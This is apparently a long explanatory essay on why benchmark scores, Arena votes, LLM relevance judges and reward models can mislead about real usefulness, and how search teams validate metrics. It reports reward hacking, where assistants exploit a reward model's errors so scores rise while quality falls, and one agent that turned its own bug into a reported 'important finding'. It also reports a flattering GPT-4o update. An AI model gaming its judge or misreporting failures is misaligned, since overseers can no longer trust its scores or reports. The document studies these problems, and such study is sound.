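A developer could not have predicted these results from a standard benchmark. Bean and colleagues selected 236 questions on the same conditions from MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. The models usually passed, but their scores were largely unrelated to how participants did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while participants using it succeeded less than 20% of the time. Replacing the participants with AI models that played patients didn't predict the results either. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 61% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios from real people.

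Some of the gap between models and people may reflect how the researchers scored answers. An answer counted if it included one relevant condition, so longer lists had an advantage, and participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. They were also acting out a scenario for £2.25, and someone who is really ill might describe the symptoms more fully or be too distressed to do so. But the control group had the same scoring, pay and scenarios, and still did better at naming conditions.

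### Newer models and trained users

The participants used these models between August and October 2024, and current models are far stronger. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but left open whether users would benefit.

*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, from November 2026, tested three models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three sometimes understated how urgent a problem was and made major safety errors, especially in acute cases. The study tested the models without patients using them, so it doesn't show how patients would have done with their help.

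*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 American adults either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two versions of an assistant that took them through set steps to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians rated the structured conversations as more comprehensive and better suited to the patient, and people who had them more often felt prepared. This suggests that a structured conversation can reduce the problem of missing information. But the study measured ratings, not whether the appointments went better.

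Trained users have benefited much more clearly. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with an AI model got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time, and those without got it right 32.4% of the time. Medical students know which findings matter and can judge whether a suggested diagnosis fits. The cases also left more room for improvement than the Oxford scenarios, which covered common conditions that many people already know. In one case, a rare disease of the blood vessels, no student in the control group got the diagnosis.

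Experts can also have trouble telling good suggestions from bad ones. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) had 46 physicians make decisions on 16 skin cases each, and did not tell them at recruitment that the model would be wrong on some. The model made the physicians more accurate overall, but it also led them to accept incorrect advice sometimes. A benchmark score does not predict whether people will do this, or whether they will ignore correct advice, as the Oxford participants often did.

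Adam Mahdi, the Oxford study's senior author, compared the testing he wants to clinical trials of new medicines (University of Oxford, 2026). The comparison is good because a drug's effect in a test tube is also a poor guide to whether patients will take it correctly.

### Benchmarks and programmers

Programming should be an easier case, because programmers can run the code to see whether it works. In *The RealHumanEval*, Mozannar, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 243 people, mostly computer science students, 35 minutes to complete as many short coding tasks as they could. Some worked without AI, while the rest had one of seven models, which either suggested code as they typed or answered questions in a chat window.

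Without AI, people spent an average of 400 seconds on each task. They were about 10 seconds slower with the weakest models, versions of CodeLlama-7b. They were 64 seconds faster with the larger CodeLlama-34b, 78 seconds faster with GPT-3.5 and 60 seconds faster with GPT-4o, but only the GPT-3.5 difference was statistically significant. No model significantly changed how many tasks people completed.

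Mozannar and colleagues concluded that better benchmark scores do help programmers, but not in proportion. They compared the chat models on HumanEval, a benchmark of short programming problems:

| Change of model | Gain on HumanEval | Gain in users' speed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b to CodeLlama-34b | 19% | 22.8% | 2.8% to 38.7% |
| CodeLlama-34b to GPT-3.5 | 85% | 8.3% | −11.2% to 24.6% |

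The direction of the effect is convincing, but the lack of proportion is less certain. Each group had only about 25 to 35 people, so the two intervals overlap heavily, and the second gain in speed could be as large as the first. Small groups also made the early search experiments hard to interpret.

A clearer problem with the benchmark is that it tested the kind of work on which the models helped least. HumanEval consists of algorithmic problems, and AI increased the time people spent on these by 11%. It reduced the time they needed to manipulate data by about 26% and to edit existing code by 17%.

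Users' preferences were a worse guide than the benchmark. Programmers accepted 5% of CodeLlama-34b's suggestions, compared with 9% for CodeLlama-7b, and rated it less helpful, although they tended to work faster with it. In the chat version, CodeLlama-34b took about 10 seconds to reply and the others about five, which may have annoyed people without slowing them much overall. Whether an accepted suggestion was still in the code a minute later was a better signal, and CodeLlama-34b beat the smaller model on that measure.

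### From votes to ratings

The best-known public test of preferences is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and later became LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The method resembles the side-by-side comparisons of search results, but Arena's voters write their own prompts, so they know what they wanted.

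Arena can't simply rank models by the share of votes they win, because a model that faced weak opponents would look too good. It uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each AI model a rating R such that, leaving ties aside:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The number 400 only sets the scale, as it does in chess ratings. Equal ratings mean a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 100 points means 64%, and a lead of 200 means 76%. A computer finds the ratings that make the actual votes most probable.

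Suppose assistant A wins 64 of 100 votes against B, and B wins 64 of 100 against C. If we fix B's rating at 1,200, A gets 1,300 and C gets 1,100. The formula then predicts that A would win 76% of votes against C, even though voters have never compared the two. If voters do compare them and A wins only 60 of 100, no set of ratings fits all three results. The closest fit is about 1,257 for A, 1,200 for B and 1,143 for C.

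These ratings are relative, so the top model could still give bad advice. They also don't measure how much better an answer is. A 100-point lead means that a model wins nearly two-thirds of votes against another, whether voters find its answers far more useful or only slightly prefer its tone. As with thumbs ratings, people vote before acting on the answer.

### Length and style

When voters can't check an answer, they may judge it by how it looks. Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations of AI, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. It argues that voters favor confident, well-formatted answers over correct ones, and cites a winning answer that invented a line from *The Wizard of Oz*. Surge has a commercial interest in discrediting free public votes, and its reviewers' preferences are not a neutral standard, so the 52% is weak evidence of how often voters are wrong.

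In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to patients' questions. The physicians saw clear differences in quality, while the laypeople rated all three chatbots favourably. ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. With so few raters, the details are uncertain, but the laypeople's votes would have done little to identify the chatbot with the best medical advice.

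Arena corrects for this with a method called style control. It adds the differences in length and formatting between the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula, estimates how much each difference affects votes, and removes that effect from the ratings. If assistant A leads assistant B by 100 points but 50 of those points come from its longer answers, its corrected lead is 50.

Correcting for length and formatting reduces the reward for padding answers, but if people prefer longer answers because they explain more, it also penalises useful explanation. It doesn't remove the effect of flattery or confident mistakes, which don't depend on length or formatting. The right length also depends on the task. Some of the programmers in the study by Mozannar and colleagues wanted the chatbot to leave out explanations and give them only code.

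### Private testing and the best of many scores

Developers can also raise a model's rating by choosing which version to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed data from about two million votes and found that Arena let companies test several versions privately and reveal only one. Meta tested 27 in the month before it released Llama 4.

Choosing the highest of several scores introduces a bias, because every score contains some luck. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by submitting the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models fell between them on the leaderboard. Arena correctly replied that the two confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is statistical noise, but a company that publishes only its best score exploits that noise.

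The two sides disagree about the size of the bias. In their simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that these figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would differ. It estimated a bias of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

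A rough calculation supports a figure closer to Arena's. The identical copies had margins of error of about 21 points. If a company submitted 27 such copies, the best would score about 20 points too high on average. More votes would make that error smaller. A 20-point lead means winning only 53% of votes, but it can move a model up several places when many models have similar ratings.

Fresh votes remove this luck, but not the effect of choosing a version because voters like it. Arena regards that as a benefit because it helps companies find their best models. It does so only if the version that wins votes is also the most useful one. Singh and colleagues found some evidence that these can be different versions. When they trained a model on a mixture containing 70% Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark of Arena-style prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but its gains on other tasks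 were limited. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result may not apply to the leaderboard.

Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena depends on its reputation for fairness. Arena said that any developer could test versions privately and that its rules had been public since March 2024. It published scores only for models that were available to the public. Willison was disappointed that Arena's response did not address cherry-picking, because a company could still test dozens of versions and release the one that scored highest.

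### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick rose to second place on Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, users were confused because they did not find the model that good. Meta had entered a different version from the one it released. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made clear that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Surge AI describes the customised version answering a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis, without giving the time.

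Arena published more than 2,000 of the model's contests, added the released version to the leaderboard and tightened its rules. After *The Leaderboard Illusion* appeared, it also promised to label some scores as provisional. If a company had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the label would stay until the released model had received 2,000 new votes.

The episode shows that a company can train a model to win votes, and that users can then learn little from its rank about the product they receive. It doesn't prove that the votes were wrong, because the people who complained about Maverick were using a different version. The rule changes make such a substitution harder, but a company could still release the vote-winning version to everyone, as OpenAI did with its flattering update to GPT-4o.

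### Real work

The most direct way to close the gap between benchmarks and usefulness is to test models on real work. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) describe testing six models on 11 tasks from their own organisation, such as designing graphics and planning research. They graded the work by the standards they apply to employees. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, and Epoch would have rejected or revised the output on every task.

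The models did better on well-defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgment. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit too low, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

The result was the same for newer models. Hong (2026) reported in November, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees. The six included the two with the highest scores on Epoch's own index, which combines many benchmarks.

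These results strictly test whether AI can replace an employee, but they don't measure how much it helps one. A draft that meets 65% of the requirements might save its user hours, or take longer to fix than to write from scratch. The score can't distinguish these cases, and METR's first trial with software developers showed that users' impressions may not either. The average also understates progress, because Epoch removed a basic chart-making task on which Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work.

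Paid freelance work shows a similar pattern on a larger scale. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports results from the Remote Labor Index, a collection of real projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with a paid professional's. At first, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Claude Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%, almost twice the rate of the earlier Claude Opus 4.8.

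Some of that rise came from better software around the models, but it is still good evidence that recent progress extends beyond exam questions. Gains should carry over most easily in this kind of task, because the client's brief already contains the information the AI needs and the client receives a finished product instead of advice to interpret. The Oxford participants, by contrast, had to work out what to tell the AI and which of its suggestions to believe.

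## Does a learned judge stay accurate once a system is trained against it?

A learned judge usually becomes less accurate once developers train a system to score well with it, because the system learns to produce whatever the judge overrates. The system may still improve, but by less than the judge's scores suggest. Sometimes it gets worse while the scores keep rising. Search companies now use language models to grade results, and AI developers use reward models to score answers during training, because human evaluation is slow and expensive.

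### Language models as relevance assessors

Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) report in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that Microsoft's search engine Bing has used language models alongside expert labellers for most of its offline metrics since late 2022. To test the method, they had a version of GPT-4 label 3,000 query-document pairs from an old TREC collection and compared its labels with those of TREC's assessors. They measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 1 if two assessors always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance.

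The result depended heavily on the prompt, with κ ranging from 0.20 to 0.64 across 32 prompts. Asking the model to rate a page's topicality and trustworthiness before giving an overall grade raised κ by 0.21 on average. Rewording the best prompt in 42 ways produced κ values from 0.50 to 0.72, with no obvious reason for the differences. Two groups of trained people who labelled another set of TREC documents agreed with each other at a κ of 0.52, so a good prompt can match a second human assessor.

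Bing also has labels from people who judged the results of their own searches. Measured against these, GPT-4 was 28% more accurate than typical crowd workers, and Microsoft's employees were 24% more accurate. Agreement with these labels is better evidence than agreement with TREC's assessors, because the searchers knew what they wanted. The comparison may slightly overstate GPT-4's accuracy, since Microsoft used the prompt that had done best in its experiments. GPT-4 cost a twentieth as much as the crowd workers.

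*A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) tested UMBRELA, an open-source version of Bing's method, at TREC 2024. The study ranked 77 submitted systems by nDCG, once with UMBRELA's labels and once with human assessors' labels. The two rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.89, which means they agreed on about 95% of pairs of systems. When the systems were ranked on one topic at a time, τ averaged only 0.55, or agreement on about 78% of pairs.

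The contrast was sharper in 2025, when the queries were longer and the grades ran from 0 to 4. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) reports that the systems ranked in much the same order whether the labels came from a group of language models or from humans. But the best automated judges that teams submitted agreed with the assessors' labels only 30% to 34% of the time.

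Rankings of systems can stay accurate despite so many wrong labels because errors tend to cancel out over many documents, as long as they affect all systems alike. How well they cancel depends on the task and the metric. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (2026) covers another 2025 TREC evaluation, of systems that help readers assess the news, where τ was 0.87 on one task but 0.68 on the other. *NormasTCU* (2026), which used a Brazilian Portuguese collection, found that a language model's labels were good enough to compare systems by nDCG over the top ten results, but not by the share of those ten that were relevant.

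### When the ranker contains the judge

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that a relevance judge does the same job as a ranker, since both predict which documents are relevant. Anyone can therefore use the judge as the last stage of a ranker. That ranker's top results will include the documents that the judge overrates, so the judge's errors will no longer affect all systems alike.

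One team entered a system of this kind at TREC in 2024 to demonstrate the point. It pooled results from 15 preliminary rankings and used GPT-4o's judgments to order them. The system ranked fifth by UMBRELA's labels and 28th by the human assessors' labels.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated every team doing something similar by re-ranking all the submissions with UMBRELA's own labels. Among the top 60 systems, τ between the automatic and human rankings fell from 0.84 to 0.63. Twelve systems had an nDCG above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels, but only 0.68 to 0.72 by human labels. Among the top five, τ was −0.40, but this is weak evidence because it rests on ten pairs of systems, all re-ranked the same way, and on only 27 topics. The inflated scores of the twelve systems are much stronger evidence.

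The re-ranking also consistently improved the results as measured by human labels, so UMBRELA's labels contained useful information about relevance. But once the systems had used that information, the labels could no longer measure how good the systems were.

A judge can also overrate a ranker that merely resembles it. In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) compared seven rankers based on language models with an ideal ranking, which they made by sorting the same documents by human label. On queries from 2019, the ideal ranking had an nDCG of 0.89 by human labels, and the best of the seven rankers had 0.75. With Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge, the ideal ranking scored 0.86 and all seven rankers scored higher, up to 0.95.

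The ideal ranking is built from the human labels, so it scores highest on them by definition, and any other judge would narrow its lead. But errors unrelated to the rankers would not reverse the order, so the judge and the rankers must have something in common. They may share mistakes, or they may both rate highly some good documents that the assessors had marked down. The experiment can't show which. It did rule out a simple bias toward model-written text, at least for these models, because the judge's grades did not rise when a Gemini model rewrote the documents.

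Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, found the same pattern with eight re-rankers, models that reorder an initial list of results. They used each model to judge all eight, and every one gave its highest scores to its own rankings and those of models from the same family. Some of this is inevitable, because a list sorted by a model's own scores will do well by those scores. The high scores for related models are more worrying, because a company that uses a different model as its judge might still have this problem.

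Several of these judges had agreed closely with human assessors about systems submitted to TREC from 2019 to 2023, with τ as high as 0.94. So a judge that agrees with people about past systems may still be unfair when it scores a new system built on a model similar to its own.

### How developers fit a reward model

A reward model is more exposed to this problem because developers train an assistant directly on its scores. They fit the reward model to pairs of answers in which people have picked the better one, though some developers use other models or automatic checks instead. The reward model gives each answer a score r, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into the probability that people prefer one answer to the other, much as it does with Arena's ratings.

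For each pair, the fitting procedure computes a penalty that grows as the predicted probability of people's actual choice falls:

penalty = log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen))

The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, and 1.31 if the scores are reversed. Training adjusts the reward model to minimize the average penalty.

Developers usually test the learned judge on pairs of answers held back from its training, counting how often it scores the preferred answer higher. This accuracy is a kind of directional agreement, and it has two weaknesses as a guide to training an assistant. Existing models wrote the answers in the held-back pairs, but training may push the assistant towards quite different ones. Accuracy also counts every wrong pair equally, although one large overestimate that training can exploit does more damage than many small errors.

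### The selection effect

A simple model shows why scores rise faster than quality. Suppose an assistant writes 100 answers to a prompt and a judge picks the one with the highest score. Each score is the answer's true value plus an error. The true values and errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal values is 2.51 on average, so the winning score averages 1.41 × 2.51, or about 3.5. Value and error have the same distribution, so on average each makes up half of a given score, and the winning answer's true value averages about 1.8.

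The winner's score is too high because it includes luck, as does the best score from many private tests on Arena. Selection still helps a lot. A random answer has an average true value of 0, and even selection by a perfect judge would raise that average to only 2.5.

The outcome is very different if the errors have heavy tails, meaning extreme errors are much more common than under a normal distribution. The last column of this table assumes errors from a Cauchy distribution. Half of them lie between −1 and 1, but one in 100 is above 32.

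| Answers to choose from | Winning score, normal errors | True value, normal errors | True value, heavy-tailed errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 0.06 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.006 |

When the judge's errors have heavy tails, the highest score among 100 answers is typically about 46. True values rarely exceed 3, so the answer with the largest error nearly always wins. The choice is then almost random with respect to quality, and the gain from picking the top-scoring answer disappears.

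A judge's accuracy on pairs is a poor predictor of how good its choice from many answers will be. The judge with heavy-tailed errors picks the better of two random answers about 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the judge with normal errors. But a judge with larger normal errors could also be right 65% of the time, and its choice from 100 answers would have a true value of about 1.1, compared with 0.06 for the heavy-tailed judge.

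In this model, heavy selection can erase the benefit of using the judge, but it can't make answers worse than average. That happens only if whatever causes the judge's large errors also makes answers worse, as flattery did in the ChatGPT update of April 2025.

### Benchmark accuracy and trained assistants

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness. Their benchmark has 1,865 prompts, most of them with one correct answer and three wrong ones. They used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers on tests of maths, coding, factual knowledge and other skills. Reward models that scored higher on the benchmark tended to pick better answers, with a correlation of 0.87.

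They then used 17 reward models to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. The benchmark could roughly identify the poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good assistants. The assistant's performance dropped sharply when it and the reward model were built from different starting models, even if the reward model had one of the top benchmark scores. Performance also fell when the reward model had been trained on different prompts from the assistant.

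The difference between the two experiments makes sense because picking from 16 answers limits how far a system can exploit the reward model's errors, and those answers all come from an unchanged model. Training keeps changing the assistant, so the reward model has to score answers increasingly unlike those it was trained on.

*R-Align* (2026) describes a more dramatic failure. It compared two reward models with similar accuracy on several benchmarks, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, by training the same 8-billion-parameter assistant with each. The reward rose steadily in both runs. The assistant trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on independent tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions, but the average score of the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. This is only one pair, but it shows that reward models with similar accuracy can produce opposite results.

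In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), an assistant trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward partly by writing longer answers. With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, answer length stayed much more stable and accuracy on a maths competition was about 3% higher, although coding results barely differed. Reward models with higher scores on the original RewardBench were generally better, but a higher score did not always lead to a better assistant.

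*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) points out that some of a judge's errors are harmless to training and some even help. For instance, a wrong score for an answer that the assistant would never write has no effect. Developers could therefore try to count only the harmful errors. The paper weights errors by the harm they do, and this usually predicts the trained model's quality better than plain accuracy does, though the correlation with quality is sometimes still weak.

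### The over-optimisation curves

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the best-known measurements of this decline in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Collecting human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, optimised a language model against the smaller models, and tracked the large model's scores for the answers.

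The smaller model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose, peaked and then fell. The researchers described the large model's score with two formulas, one for picking the best of n answers and one for reinforcement learning:

best of n: score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constant α reflects how quickly quality rises at first, and β how quickly the judge's errors erode the gain. For best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α/(2β). The peak was higher with larger reward models and with those trained on more data.

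The 2022 curves come from small models, and a reward model stood in for human judges. Later work confirms the central finding that reward can keep rising while quality falls, but its results on reward model size conflict. The larger reward model was safer in *Nemotron-Cascade*, while in *R-Align* the assistant collapsed with the 32-billion-parameter reward model but not with the one less than half its size. Not every training run reaches the decline, and most of the well-matched reward models that Malik and colleagues tested led to similar gains. Developers therefore can't use the 2022 curves to determine how much training is safe.

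### Fresh labels

The most direct remedy is to collect new human labels for the answers the trained system now produces. In the model with 100 answers, a second assessor whose errors were independent of the first judge's would give the winner about 1.8 on average, compared with the first judge's 3.5. The new labels correct the estimate, and developers can use them to refit the judge, which removes some of the errors that had inflated the system's scores.

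Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic updated their reward models and assistants about once a week with new human comparisons (*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2022). In a controlled test that held the total amount of data fixed, crowd workers preferred the assistant whose training data included comparisons of newer models' answers.

Bing monitors its relevance judge in a similar way. Thomas and colleagues report that every week, trained assessors relabel a sample of the results the judge recently labeled. This can reveal a decline in the judge's accuracy if the sample includes results from the newest rankers. But fresh labels can't correct errors that the human raters share, and raters who like flattery will keep rewarding it.

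### Several judges

Developers can also combine several judges, because an answer that one judge overrates may not score as well with the others. In the model with normal errors, averaging five judges with independent errors raises the winner's true value from 1.8 to 2.3. If the judges share 80% of the variance in their errors, the true value rises only to about 1.85.

Coste, Anwar and colleagues measured the benefit in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), using a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues. They trained several reward models and scored each answer cautiously, for example by taking the lowest of the models' scores. This almost eliminated over-optimisation when picking the best of n answers and improved performance by up to 70%. In reinforcement learning, it prevented over-optimisation when combined with a small penalty for drifting from the starting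 model.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They found that combining reward models reduced the exploitation of errors but did not end it, because all the models made some of the same mistakes. Groups worked better when their members had been pretrained separately (pretraining is the initial stage of learning from a large body of text) than when they differed only in later training. The evidence from search is consistent with this, since judges in Meng and colleagues' experiment overrated other models from their own family. Five versions of one model therefore give much less protection than five independent models would.

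### Limits on drift

Most reinforcement learning from human ratings already includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

training score = reward − β × KL divergence

The β here is a weight the developer chooses, unrelated to the β in the over-optimisation curves. The penalty keeps the assistant closer to the kind of answers the reward model learned from. But Gao and colleagues found that it worked much like stopping the training early, and did not measurably improve quality at a given distance from the starting model. Malik and colleagues used such a penalty in all their training runs, and mismatched reward models still gave poor results at both penalty strengths they tried.

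Heavy-tailed errors can make the KL penalty completely ineffective. Suppose a nonsensical answer has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 10,000. If training raises that chance to one in 1,000, the average reward rises by about 10, but the KL divergence is only about 0.006. The assistant has barely changed by this measure, and 999 of 1,000 answers are no better than before.

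Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved a general version of this result in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). They also examined open-source reward models and found errors consistent with light tails, which suggests this extreme failure is not typical. Limiting drift still helps slow the exploitation of ordinary errors, but the developer needs fresh human labels to know when to stop training.

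## How can a metric be tested before it decides launches?

A team can test a metric on changes whose effect on users it already knows, and reject the metric if it moves the wrong way. Search and recommendation companies do this by deliberately making their own systems worse, applying the metric to old experiments, and following some users for months. These tests catch many bad metrics, but passing them shows only that a metric works for the kinds of change tested. This is a bigger problem for AI assistants, because a new version can win approval in ways that no earlier version did.

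Thomas, Kazai and colleagues (2024) note that researchers usually judge a metric by its validity and its sensitivity, meaning its ability to detect a small change without an enormous amount of data. A metric needs both. Page load time is very sensitive to some changes but is a poor measure of whether the results are good, and a valid metric that never moves during a test can't guide a decision.

### Making the system worse on purpose

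The simplest test is to make a change that everyone agrees is bad, show it to a random group of users, and see whether the metric falls. The arXiv.org experiment worked this way, and none of its eight usage metrics reliably followed the known order of quality. In a similar experiment published in 2013, Bing's engineers deliberately made search results less relevant. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) recount in *Evaluating for the Long Term* that users first put more effort into rewording their queries to complete the same tasks, then gradually lost confidence and came back less often.

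The test is more useful if the team degrades the results by several different amounts. Suppose a metric falls clearly when the team replaces a tenth of good results with poor ones, but doesn't move when the team replaces a fiftieth. If a later test shows "no significant change" in that metric, the team cannot rule out a loss of the smaller size.

Passing the test shows only that the metric detects the kinds of damage the team thought to try. A metric that falls when results are off topic may still rise when titles become more misleading. The test also gives some people worse results, so companies have a reason to keep it short. However, the Bing result suggests that a short test can give the wrong answer.

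### Replaying past experiments

A company that has already run thousands of A/B tests can check a new metric without exposing anyone to worse results. It takes old experiments whose outcomes it knows, computes the new metric from their logs, and counts how often the metric would have correctly identified the change as good or bad. *Measuring Metrics* (Dmitriev and Wu, 2016) describes the system Bing built for this.

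The hard part is deciding whether each experiment made users better off. Bing could not count every launched change as good, because some had no effect on users and others were only a step towards something bigger. It also ran many useful experiments that it never meant to launch. So for each experiment in one collection, the person who ran it and a panel of experts judged whether users had been better off, using user studies and feedback as well as the existing metrics. Judgements based on those metrics alone would have favoured the metrics Bing hoped to replace.

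The team chose these experiments because they were informative, and included known bugs and cases where the current metrics had failed. Such a collection helps reveal differences between metrics but doesn't represent ordinary experiments. Dmitriev and Wu therefore advise also checking any promising metric on a random sample of experiments, after removing faulty ones. If a change seems to double revenue, for example, they consider it almost certain that the experiment was set up incorrectly.

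They score a metric's sensitivity in two ways. One is the average size of its test statistic (the observed difference divided by its standard error) across all experiments. The other is the share of experiments in which the metric changed significantly. To measure whether the metric agrees with the verdicts, they use this formula:

label agreement = (w₁ × larger count − w₂ × smaller count) / number of experiments

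The two counts cover only experiments in which the metric changed significantly. The first counts those in which it rose when users were better off or fell when they were worse off, and the second counts those in which it moved the other way. The formula takes the larger count as agreement because for some metrics, such as loading time, a fall is good. The weights w₁ and w₂ add up to 1 and determine how heavily the formula penalizes errors.

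In practice Bing mostly set w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0, so that only agreements counted. The following invented results from 100 experiments show what difference this makes:

| Metric | Right | Wrong | No significant change | Score, agreements only | Score, equal weights | Right when significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 28 | 42 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 52% |
| B | 30 | 2 | 68 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 94% |
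| C | 8 | 0 | 92 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 100% |

Metric A is hardly better than chance, yet a score that counts only agreements rates it equal to metric B. Dmitriev and Wu defend this simpler score by arguing that errors usually have known causes and that analysts can spot them from other metrics. This is reasonable when an analyst examines each experiment, but it would be dangerous if the metric alone decided launches or if developers trained a system to maximise it.

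Metric C resembles sessions per user, the measure Bing adopted after its bug raised queries and revenue. Sessions per user had the lowest label agreement of the common metrics Dmitriev and Wu compared, though they still regard it as closely tied to user value in principle. It scored badly because a two-week experiment rarely changes how often people need to search or persuades enough of them to switch search engines.

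Among the simple metrics, clicks on ordinary web results agreed best with the verdicts. Bing's best metrics, which it kept secret, used a more elaborate definition of a successful search. When clicks on advertisements or queries per user rose, users were usually worse off. The Bing bug showed the same pattern, but this evidence comes from a collection of experiments.

Replay can also settle details of a metric's design. Bing compared the time until a user's first click with the time until the first "long" click, after which the user stays away from the search engine for at least 30 seconds. Switching to long clicks nearly doubled the metric's sensitivity and tripled its agreement with the verdicts, without adding errors. Changing the threshold from 30 seconds to 15 or 60 made little difference.

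The method needs a lot of data and computing time. Dmitriev and Wu calculate that 100 two-week experiments would require nearly four years' worth of logs, or dozens of petabytes. Bing cut the computing time for one evaluation from about 100 hours to about five by storing extracts in advance, but the panel's judgements remained slow and costly.

### Long-run holdout groups

A holdout group is a random set of users whom a company keeps on the old version for months after everyone else has moved to the new one. Comparing the groups later shows whether the results from the first two weeks predicted the long-term effect. When Facebook sent people only the more relevant notifications, they spent less time on Facebook at first, but after a year they were spending more time there than people without the change.

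Such reversals appear to be rare. Sigerson and colleagues report the views of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The experts largely agreed that short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign, and expected exceptions mainly in changes to the quality or relevance of content, aggressive money-making in games, and pricing. Kohavi and colleagues found no experiment at Microsoft in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

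This is reassuring for most launches, but changes to content quality are the kind that ranking teams make. The Microsoft finding may also leave out small reversals, because a gain that turned into a loss counted only if both were significant. The experts were mostly discussing long-run business outcomes, and a change can keep people coming back for years without benefiting them.

Even when an effect keeps the same sign over time, its size can change a great deal. In a test at Pinterest, badges raised daily users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. At the music service Pandora, the effects of advertising after a year could be more than double those after two months.

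According to the experts, ranking changes in social feeds take about a month to produce half of their eventual effect on daily users. If the effect approaches its final level exponentially, a one-week test captures about 15% of it and a two-week test about 28%. A team relying on such a short test might dismiss a harmful change because the loss looked too small to matter.

The largest platforms run between 10,000 and more than 100,000 experiments a year, so they can't keep a separate holdout for each. They need a short-term measure that predicts the long-term result.

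### Surrogate outcomes

Medical researchers have the same problem. A trial of a heart drug may need years to show whether patients live longer, so researchers may measure blood pressure instead. A measure that stands in for the final outcome is called a surrogate.

A surrogate needs more than a correlation with the outcome. Ross Prentice, a statistician, set out a stricter condition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. Prentice (1989) requires the outcome to be independent of the treatment once the surrogate is known. For an outcome Y, a surrogate S and a treatment W, a simplified version is:

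probability of Y given S and W = probability of Y given S

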